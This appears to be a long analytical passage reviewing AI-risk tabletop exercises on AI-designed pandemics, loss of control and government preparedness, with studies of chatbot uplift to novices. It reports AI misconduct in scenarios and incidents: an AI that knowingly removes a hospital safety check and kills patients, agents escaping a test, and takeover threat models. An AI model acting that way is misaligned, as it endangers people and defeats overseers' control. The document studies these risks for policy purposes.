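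In the second move, set in July 2026, the vaccine has worked and the pandemic is slowing. An anarchist group then claims responsibility, and intelligence agencies find that it recruited disgruntled scientists and used AI to design the virus. The discussion turned from health to security. The pair playing the UN's disarmament office opened an investigation into the use of biological weapons, but warned that attribution would be hard because the work had spanned several countries. The American and European pairs called for better laboratory security.

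These players did rehearse a response, and their priorities differed from those in Munich a year later. FP Analytics drew lessons about sharing medical supplies more fairly, countering false information and funding biodefence between emergencies, as well as rules for AI and laboratories. How long the vaccine takes probably explains part of the difference. In the 2024 story, AI helps to deliver a vaccine within about seven months, so players saw AI as a help as well as a threat. In NTI's story, the vaccine comes too late for 60 million people, which makes prevention look like the only good option. CEPI also helps to lead a campaign to produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. FP Analytics kept control of the findings, but players will tend to favour fast vaccines after a story in which one succeeds.

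The players in 2024 called for suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Screening was voluntary at the time. According to researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, US rules improve screening for federally funded research but still do not bind every private supplier.

### A pandemic that nobody intended

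In Viral Uplift, unlike both Munich exercises, the pandemic starts with an accident. As the virus spreads, several states and other groups race to acquire AI-designed weapons of the same kind, so the players have to manage an outbreak and an arms race at the same time. Shenk and colleagues report that each run had an average of 12 players, who were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

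The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted ways to monitor who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Attribution had dominated Robot Insurgency, but four disputes shaped the players' advice in this exercise. The two Munich exercises touched on all four.

### Is AI a force multiplier or a game changer?

A force multiplier makes an existing kind of weapons programme faster or cheaper, while a game changer lets people do what they could not do before. If AI is only a force multiplier, a government can respond by expanding its existing biodefence, but that may not be enough if AI is a game changer.

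The NTI players thought AI was making weapons easier to build and increasing the harm they could do. But they agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently make a virus like the one in the story. Some added that AI cannot remove the need for materials, equipment and practical skill. One player doubted that states need AI's help, since they can already hire experts. Another expected AI to help terrorists mainly with attack and governments mainly with defence.

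Much of this dispute comes from treating several risks as one. In a RAND (2026) podcast, the biologist Steph Guerra separates three: AI could help people acquire a weapon, get past biosecurity controls, or design something that does not exist in nature. AI might add to what people can already do in the first case and fundamentally change what they can do in the third, and a government would need different defences against each risk.

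### Restrict the models or pursue the attackers?

NTI's players favoured managed access, which suits specialised design tools because their users are mostly scientists whose institutions can vouch for them. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot with millions of users. It also fails once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, as the ministers in the European exercises on cyber misuse found.

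Pursuing attackers means using intelligence and police work to find them before they act. The NTI players suggested watching supply chains, financial transactions and communications for signs of a weapons programme. This approach doesn't depend on whether the group used an AI model or which one it used. But it would not have prevented the release in Viral Uplift, because that was an accident. Preventing accidents requires laboratory safety, which FP Analytics also recommended strengthening.

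The choice depends largely on how many people might attack. Intelligence agencies can watch a few dozen suspicious groups closely. If AI gave many thousands of people the ability to make a weapon, controls on tools and materials would work better, because they apply to everyone. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND propose doing both. Their strategy has nine layers because, they reason, someone could get past any one layer but would struggle to get past them all.

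### What would deter an attack?

Governments usually deter attacks by threatening retaliation, which requires knowing who was responsible and deciding in advance what deserves it. In Viral Uplift, both are difficult. A government would have to decide whether a rival's attempt to acquire such a virus justified action before anyone released it, and whether a catastrophic accident called for the same response as an attack.

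AI may help to identify the culprit, but not yet reliably enough to justify military retaliation. FP Analytics cites a 2018 study in which an AI system matched engineered DNA to the correct laboratory, out of 2,230, 48% of the time. That would give investigators a useful lead, but a secret laboratory would probably be missing from the data. Even if attribution were certain, it might not deter a group like KILL-9, whose members wanted an apocalypse.

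A second kind of deterrence makes an attack less likely to succeed, and it does not require officials to identify anyone or agree on a threshold. If a country can detect an outbreak early and vaccinate quickly, a biological weapon achieves less and becomes less attractive. Severance and colleagues make this argument, and Axios reports that RAND's August strategy also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. The same preparedness helps in a natural pandemic.

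### Security against openness

Academic scientists usually share their tools freely, and restrictions could slow the research that produces vaccines. NTI's players thought managed access might reconcile openness with security, since scientists could still use, check and maintain a tool that not everyone could download. They worried that researchers in poorer countries would lose out if the rules were too strict. In 2024, the pair playing Africa's public health agency had made a related complaint, that Africa was suffering from a virus it had not made, designed with technology it had not developed.

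The players also disagreed about who should write the rules. In 2024, the pair playing the AI coalition argued that technology companies should regulate themselves because they understand the risks best, while the pair playing the World Health Organization wanted preventive regulation. NTI's players broadly favoured letting developers take the lead, and several cited DNA suppliers' voluntary screening as a model.

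That precedent only partly supports them. The industry created standards before any law required them, but voluntary screening leaves out suppliers that choose not to join. Two of the 14 NTI players worked for Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA. They had relevant expertise, but also an interest in how the group judged the industry.

### Where the exercises agree

All three exercises led to calls for better disease surveillance and early warning. This was the top priority in Viral Uplift, the European and Chinese pairs raised it in 2024, and NTI included it in its recommendations. The Belfer Center researchers, who did not run an exercise, reach a similar conclusion, noting that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

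The agreement is less independent than it looks, because the chair of CEPI, which supported the 2024 simulation, and a senior scientist from RAND both played in NTI's exercise. Surveillance is still worthwhile whether a virus comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. But it detects an outbreak only after it has begun, so it allows an earlier response without preventing the release.

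Apart from surveillance, players' priorities largely followed the roles that designers gave them. Players advising an American president asked for intelligence about rivals, those representing countries with few vaccines asked for more, and those on a commission on AI tools proposed controls on the tools. A government that wants a full list of its weaknesses would therefore need to run the same outbreak scenario with players in several roles.

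### How much does AI help?

Each scenario assumes that AI contributed to the virus, so the evidence for that has to come from outside the exercises.

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container to a government building beside the West Wing of the White House to brief officials on AI and pandemics. According to a RAND commentary, the container held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration made the danger vivid, but it was weak evidence that chatbots make it easier to cause a pandemic. Casagrande was already an expert, nobody compared his results with what he could have done without a chatbot, and having the ingredients does not show that someone could assemble them.

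A proper test compares people who have AI with similar people who do not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of this kind in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus.

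The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of that time did not have a very large effect on novices, but a modest effect is still quite possible.

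The effect was far larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had worked without AI. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and involved no laboratory work.

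The contrast relates to a question that one of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), had set out to examine. By early 2025, an OpenAI model could outperform 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether this would help a beginner do laboratory work. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better by watching than by reading.

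### The argument over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Many experts, including some of NTI's players, have treated it as a barrier that AI cannot remove. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this assumption is dangerous. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down laboratory procedures. They conclude from these cases that words can convey most of what a determined person needs. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 on a test case and judged the guidance accurate.

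The laboratory trial, published two months later, supports them on one point. The researchers had expected keeping human cells alive in culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI learned to do it. Accurate instructions were not enough for the whole sequence, though, and nearly everyone failed at some stage. The trial tested what people managed to do, whereas Brent and McKelvey tested what the models wrote. The chatbots also often gave participants wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, which a user who already knew the field might have caught.

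The trial tested whether chatbots could teach beginners to carry out laboratory work, but the attackers in the exercises were not beginners. KILL-9 had its own microbiologists, the anarchists in the 2024 exercise had recruited scientists, and both groups used AI to design a virus. The trial's result therefore casts doubt on a scenario in which an untrained person makes a weapon with a chatbot's help, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could help a skilled team do something worse than it could without AI. A government choosing a scenario should decide which of these risks it is worried about, since the first calls for limits on the information chatbots give the public and the second calls for controls on specialised tools and laboratories.

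### What newer models leave unknown

Participants in the trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A newer model might make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People may also have become better at using AI, which matters because the chatbots in Zhang's study often scored higher alone than the novices using them.

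GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can run some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier chatbots could only explain how to do it. These agents could give more people access to specialised tools, and they let experts try far more designs than before. Scientists have used AI to design entirely new viruses, according to the RAND podcast, though these infect only bacteria. Automated laboratories could eventually take over some of the manual work at which novices failed.

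Developers make their own judgements before each release, based partly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, too few to measure anything but a very large effect.

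Even a precise measurement of how much AI helps novices would not directly show how much it raises the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered the possibility that a repeat of the trial would find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They estimated that, if it did, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. An attacker also needs materials, a motive and luck, and AI affects these less. The forecasters had also overestimated the first trial's result, so their exact figure is not very reliable.

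### Keeping a scenario credible without publishing a recipe

An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread. This risk is greater in biological exercises than in most others, because an attacker might also learn something from a scenario that experts find convincing.

Designers can reduce the hazard by putting the detail where responders need it. NTI invented the country, the extremist group and the virus, and described the AI tools by their general function without naming products. It was much more precise about consequences, with staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, modeling how the disease would spread through six regions of the world using data from real outbreaks and estimates of each region's ventilator supply. Officials can use such a model to debate shortages, travel and vaccines seriously without learning how the virus was made. FP Analytics gave even less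 detail about the virus, and its players still had plenty to decide.

Because the designers have left out the details, most players must take the scenario's central assumption on trust. An official told that AI helped to create a virus, for example, cannot judge how plausible that is. The White House officials who looked at Casagrande's sealed container were in the same position. NTI's players called their scenario realistic, and some of them had the expertise to judge, but a room of generalists would not have it.

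Independent review can help with this. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. An exercise team could ask a similar group to check the technical story in private, then tell players only that the reviewers found it plausible and how confident they were. The reviewers could also remove any detail that players don't need to make decisions.

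## What have exercises on recursive self-improvement and loss of control found?

Reviewers can check an outbreak scenario against real outbreaks, but no company has yet gone through full recursive self-improvement, so reviewers have no comparable cases for it. Designers therefore have to invent how the crisis works as well as where it happens. The players' decisions are usually better evidence than the scenario's events.

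### A crisis with no first day

Exercise designers have to choose how fast a scenario unfolds. For an outbreak, they can base the speed on influenza or Ebola. Estimates suggest that AI research will accelerate, but a shortage of computing power or data could prevent this, so one team could defend a scenario that lasts a few months and another a scenario that lasts ten years. Players would need emergency powers in the shorter scenario but would have time to pass laws in the longer one.

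The early signs would also appear inside companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run the game Intelligence Rising, observe that AI research has become much more secretive over the past several years. They think anyone who relies on public information probably has a limited or mistaken picture of it. This applies to both the people who write scenarios and the officials who play them.

It is also hard to say when such a crisis begins. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed preparations with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. The participants broadly agreed that AI could pose serious economic and security risks, but they expected those risks to emerge as systems gain abilities, not at a single technical milestone. A tabletop exercise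 needs an event that prompts officials to meet. Smith and colleagues opened Robot Insurgency with deaths in Los Angeles, but if a company's research sped up a little each month, nobody would have an obvious reason to convene the National Security Council.

Loss of control can be just as hard to recognize at first. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a written scenario, a hospital network asks an AI called Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. The AI removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the system faster, and weeks later four intensive care patients die. To an official, this would look like a software fault at a hospital until the developer's researchers read the AI's logs and discover that it knew about the risk of overdoses and went ahead anyway.

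Loss of control may have no clear first day, so some researchers have proposed scales for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* uses a framework with five levels of severity, intended to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. Exercise designers could use either scale by giving players evidence that gets worse one level at a time and recording when they decide to act.

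*The Loss of Control Playbook* also recommends managing the risk through where an AI system is used, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. Players could decide these things before anything goes wrong, without understanding the system's motives. In the hospital story, a rule that only a person may remove a safety check could have saved the patients.

### Giving players something to react to

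Designers can build gradual progress into an exercise in several ways, such as using a research-speed multiplier, which compares a company's progress with what it would have achieved without AI. *AI 2027*, a written scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, uses such a multiplier to track its fictional companies.

A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes three months of ordinary progress in each calendar month. If two companies start level and only one reaches that speed, after six months it will have made 18 months of progress and its rival six, a gap of one year. The multiplier also makes an existing lag harder to close. A company six months behind a rival working at triple speed would need 18 months at the ordinary pace to reach the rival's current position. Small leads therefore matter a great deal in these scenarios. In the AI Futures scenario about competing AIs, the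 leading American company is only about a month ahead of its domestic competitors, and the Chinese company's lag of just over six months counts as "a lifetime".

Intelligence Rising uses a technology tree. In the online version, the tree has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world, and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. It has four levels, and the highest includes AGI. Teams can spend research effort on projects that increase their research capacity, so the rules include a simple form of recursive self-improvement.

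In RAND's Two Moonshots, players learn that a rival is about to take the lead, but the game does not model the research. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another RAND game, which is mainly about relations between countries. Its players act as national leaders who have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

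All these devices make the crisis clearer than it would be in reality. Players can see how fast research is moving from a multiplier on a chart, whereas a real government would have to find out from the companies, which might not know either.

### Intelligence Rising: 43 races to advanced AI

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried the idea behind Intelligence Rising as free-form role play in 2017 and gave it a fixed structure in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their study of the game in October 2024, and the journal *Futures* published it in February 2025. The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

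The teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn covers about two years, and teams can keep their policy actions and research secret. New AI products have harmful side effects that reduce a "global stability" score unless someone deals with them. If a team tries to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator checks whether it is safe, usually by rolling dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

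The study draws on the memories of three facilitators, all of whom helped design the game. They completed a form about the main events after 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms, asked them to list their observations separately and then helped them group the results. Separate lists make it harder for one person's view to dominate, but the facilitators had been comparing notes for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

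Twelve patterns recurred across the games. Companies almost always raced each other when research was public, and in most games governments joined the race by backing, funding or buying from companies. Espionage was common, and teams that had neglected security often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their AI model or research secrets. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

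Some of these patterns tell us about the players, and others mostly reflect the rules.

| Pattern | What players did | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Companies tried to advance as fast as possible | Teams compete to win, and one team's gain is usually another's loss |
| Slow government | Some government players worked on misinformation or data rules while companies pursued mass automation | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
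| Fragile cooperation | A few games produced a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party cheated | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Attacks on the leader | In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner | Teams can build up military and cyber power and use it |
| No delay at the end | No team postponed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns | The facilitator explicitly offered a delay in almost every game |

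The finding about slow government deserves the most caution, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, but the designers also decided how much harm each new product would do. Even so, players rarely found a way to avoid these outcomes. Government players who acted before a problem appeared often did too little, and those who adopted strong safety policies early sometimes lost interest later.

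The refusal to delay is more revealing because the rules allowed players to wait. Many already knew about the dangers of advanced AI, and in almost every game at least one team had argued for safety. Even so, a game may exaggerate the temptation to go ahead. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a player who waited would miss the ending and nobody would suffer if the gamble failed, whereas a company's directors would have to face the consequences.

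Players were more willing to stop earlier in the game. Some agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI, and the facilitators say this frequently led to better outcomes, though they consider it less realistic. The best results came when countries recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify each other's promises. Deals that teams rushed near the end usually failed. This suggests that governments would do better to start work on verification while no one is close to winning, when each side has less to gain by cheating.

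The facilitators changed their own views as well. They became much more worried that a country losing the race would start a war, because it might see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence. They therefore came to see guaranteeing each country's independence as critical in any future where one AI system becomes dominant.

### Who played, and whom they pretended to be

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies. The study's list of clients has no category for governments. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

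The games are therefore better evidence of how people interested in AI expect governments to behave than of how officials would behave. This limitation matters most for China. Players usually portrayed it as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety, but most of them came from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Governments should not rely on these games to conclude that China would be cautious.

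One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. From conversations during and after games, the facilitators got the impression that players had greatly changed their views on how much AI could transform society. They had begun separate research with surveys and interviews to measure the effect.

In 2019, the game's designers made AI advance faster than they thought likely, to show players that progress might surprise them. By 2024, they had concluded that this faster pace was surprisingly close to reality. However, they had not intended it as a forecast, and they judged its accuracy themselves. They also did not anticipate important features of the real race, including the extent to which small start-ups would lead it.

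### Two Moonshots: how long is there to act?

Unlike teams in Intelligence Rising, who have to earn a lead, players in Two Moonshots hear about one and have to decide whether to believe it. Predd, Chessen and Smith report on six runs of Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. In turn 1, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

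The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it claimed. The company had a reason to exaggerate, since it wanted help. Players considered ways to remove obstacles to American research, such as investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players' advice depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought the government had. For example, a country that was a year late might still catch up if AGI meant a system that could do most office work, but if it meant a system that could quickly design its own successors, the first country to build one might gain a permanent lead. Players who believed in such a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal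 procedures. They were also more inclined to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The two groups could have given the president opposite advice even if they had agreed on every fact about the company's system.

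The script made an argument over definitions likely, because it gave players a company's claim to have reached AGI and left them to decide what that meant. Even so, the exercise shows that officials in a crisis could spend their time arguing about a word when the practical question is how long a lead would last. Players wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly. A briefing paper could help by replacing "AGI" with specific questions that officials could check, such as whether the system can do a research team's work without supervision and how soon a rival could copy it.

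Girven lists the needs that recurred across the six runs: credible technical verification, a way to deal with many AI companies at once, rapid threat analysis and the ability to act quickly. Other RAND exercises led to similar recommendations. After 26 games on economic disruption, the analysts recommended that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what companies report. Seven games on foreign interference, in which China exploited American anger over AI, led to a call for more government insight into how companies develop AI.

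This agreement across different scenarios makes the need more credible than any single session could. But the same organisation wrote the scripts and interpreted the notes, and its standard method includes asking which capabilities players lack. Better evidence would come from giving only some groups an independent assessment of the company's system and seeing whether it changes their advice.

### Losing control in five different stories

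The 26 games in RAND's synthesis on loss of control used five scenarios. Two concerned energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The range of settings is useful because a government might first encounter a loss of control as an energy or business problem. Using several scenarios also helps distinguish needs that arise in all of them from those that result from the design of one.

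All 26 games, however, began with a future in which AGI was advancing faster than governments could manage it. If players concluded that governments were too slow, they were partly repeating the designers' premise. RAND's economic study also covers 26 games. Both studies include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so some sessions may appear in both, and the studies may provide less separate evidence than their totals suggest.

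RAND paid for the synthesis with its own income and gifts, some from donors such as Good Ventures and Longview that also fund work on AI risk. RAND says donors did not influence the findings, though donors can still affect which risks researchers have the money to study.

An exercise that starts after control has failed also tends to produce ideas for responding, while research without players can give more attention to prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and make systems secure from the start. Designers could base an exercise on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test. They could begin it before the agents escape and ask players what they would have required of OpenAI.

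### Written futures, and what players add

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a race between companies that ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

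Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving around the date they considered most likely, but that their median date was somewhat later. The two can differ because the possible dates stretch far into the future. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2029. Officials who use the scenario in an exercise should treat its date as an early but serious possibility.

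*AI 2027* cites Kokotajlo's record in support of its method. In 2021, he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated the rise of chatbots, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is a reason to take his later work seriously, but he and his co-authors chose which successes to list, and correct predictions about products and prices do not show that he is right about an intelligence explosion.

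AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead describes the future that its authors recommend. In this scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must make all their AI research public, so governments can see what is happening and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. The authors do not expect governments to adopt this plan, but they offer the later events in the story as predictions of what would follow if governments did.

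They wrote it as a story because they believe most AI policy proposals fail what they call "scenario scrutiny". The test is to describe in detail a plausible future in which a proposal succeeds. This exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a short policy paper, such as who would inspect the data centres. But they also choose every country's response, so they may give opponents the moves that suit the plan.

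Players can correct this because they have their own goals. The AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among the sources for *AI 2040*, along with discussions with policymakers and staff at AI companies. The deal at the centre of the plan is a good subject for such an exercise, because parties to similar agreements in Intelligence Rising often cheated, usually when they had the research capacity to benefit from it. A game in which one team plays China and another plays a company that has lost its lead could show where they would look for loopholes in the transparency rules, but not whether real inspectors would catch any cheating.

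In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), about their paper of the same name, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller also dispute the assumption that whichever country crosses some AGI threshold first will inevitably dominate the world through an intelligence explosion. They argue that this belief is itself dangerous because it makes governments less predictable and encourages them to act on fears about a future that may not happen. They would put more effort into avoiding conflict and making society more resilient.

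The AI Futures Project has moved away from part of this picture. Its scenario about competing AIs has three close American rivals. According to *AI 2040*, the winner of a race is unlikely to have much of a lead, but even a few months in sole control of superintelligent AI could be enough for a small group to take over the world. The remaining disagreement is about what someone could do with a short lead. Factories, armies and laboratories take time to build, which supports Frelinger and Mueller's view, unless superintelligence could achieve its aims mainly through computer networks and persuasion.

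### How far has automation gone?

The scenarios assume that automating AI research will make it much faster. In its index of AI research, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research work in August. Yet the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

A simple calculation shows why both can be true. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI did a share *s* of the work, research would be 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

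| Share of the work AI does instantly | Research speed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The calculation is rough. Research could be faster than the table shows because AI also helps with work that people lead, or slower because the work that Claude leads still takes time and needs some supervision. Moving from no automation to 50% only doubles the speed, and so does moving from 80% to 90%, so a government agency that watched only the pace of progress might see little change until automation was far advanced. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the work, automation could never make research more than ten times as fast, however good AI became at the rest.

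Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, concluded that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. These loops can still speed up research, but the gains fade unless people keep adding other inputs, such as more computing power. That effect is weaker than the runaway progress in *AI 2027*, but the finding describes the present and does not rule out a change as AI takes over more of the work.

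Designers can now start exercises from these measurements instead of an announcement that AGI has arrived. Players might learn that AI leads a quarter of a company's research, then half, then four-fifths, while the company insists that its overall pace has barely changed. They would have to decide which figures to demand and who should check them, because Anthropic measures its own work in its index. Two Moonshots leaves players little time for these decisions because the company in its scenario has already claimed that AGI has arrived.

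## Which governments have held AI exercises, and what followed?

Governments are responsible for deciding which figures AI companies must hand over, but research institutes ran most of the exercises described so far and invited officials as guests. This matters most after the exercise ends. An agency that runs an exercise usually owns the plan that the players criticised, so it can rewrite the plan or ask for money to close a gap. Officials who play at an institute return to departments that may never have asked for the exercise and do not have to respond to it.

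RAND ran its 26 loss-of-control games on its own initiative. Smith and colleagues address the findings to policymakers, researchers, corporate leaders, civil society groups and the public, so no one in particular has to act on any given recommendation. The players in RAND's seven games on foreign interference included former federal officials, who know how the government works but can no longer change it. Smith and colleagues recommend putting someone clearly in charge of the response to hostile campaigns that cross state or local boundaries, but only the authorities could do that, and they had not commissioned the advice.

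Institutes have one advantage over governments in that they publish their results. Governments may keep theirs secret, especially when intelligence staff took part, so an official exercise may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

| Country | Date | Who ran it | Who took part | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June and autumn 2024 | The federal cyber agency, on company premises | About 150 AI specialists in total | A playbook for sharing information |
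| Canada | March 2025 | The Privy Council Office and a think tank | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | A public report, but no traceable change in policy |
| United Kingdom | Published June 2026 | The government's science office | Experts from government, universities and industry | Five written scenarios for departments to use |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Published July 2026 | RAND Europe and two partners | 15 to 20 senior officials in each session | A public report, but no traceable change in policy |

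### The United States: two exercises and a playbook

The clearest example of an exercise leading to a plan comes from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In June 2024, it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a fictional cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed what each organisation would tell the others and how they would respond together.

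CISA wanted to know what an AI incident requires beyond the usual response to a cyberattack. In an ordinary break-in, defenders can warn each other by sharing the attacker's internet address or a sample of the malicious program. If someone manipulates an AI model through what they type into it, the most useful evidence may be the text of the conversation, which a company might consider confidential. According to the agency's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers also looked at how companies handle an incident that unfolds in several stages, and where company and government plans fall short.

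A second exercise followed in San Francisco that autumn, at the AI company Scale AI. Axios reports that it simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial industry. By then the agency had drafted a playbook, which it tested on AI companies and on operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their work. This gave the agency a chance to correct the playbook before publishing it.

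The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems and what the agency may do with those reports. According to Axios, it includes two checklists, one for attacks in progress and one for newly discovered vulnerabilities, and directions for situations such as noticing suspicious behaviour. Its intended users are security analysts and other technical staff.

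The exercises probably influenced the playbook's contents more than the decision to write it, since CISA designed the series to inform such a document. The playbook is voluntary, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing incident can ignore it. When CISA announced the playbook, it quoted praise from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other companies, some of which had contributed to the document. Better evidence of the playbook's usefulness would be the number of incidents companies have reported under it and how quickly CISA passed on the warnings. CISA promised regular updates, which would also show whether it had learned from real incidents.

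The playbook is much narrower than what RAND's players asked for in Robot Insurgency. It helps technical staff exchange information about an attack, but it does not give anyone the authority to shut down machines across the country or open a channel to Beijing. The narrow scope probably helped the agency finish, because it could write a guide to voluntary reporting within its existing powers. A national shutdown plan would need the agreement of many departments and perhaps a new law.

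In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of the House of Representatives had also taken part in an exercise, where they discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Legislators are unusual participants because they would not run the response to such an attack, but they can pass laws and approve spending beforehand. No bill or budget decision can yet be traced to the exercise.

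### Canada: five futures and no visible decision

On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. Facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, led two of the discussion groups. The participants discussed several versions of the world in 2030, described in a background paper they had received beforehand.

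CIGI describes how three questions produced these futures:

- How far will AI have advanced by 2030? There are five possible answers, from a stall to superintelligence.
- Can people reliably control it? The answer is yes or no.
- How many companies or countries are at the frontier? The answer is many, two or one.

Multiplying 5 by 2 by 3 gives 30 combinations, and the workshop considered five of them.

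| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main response suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is about as capable as in 2025 but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
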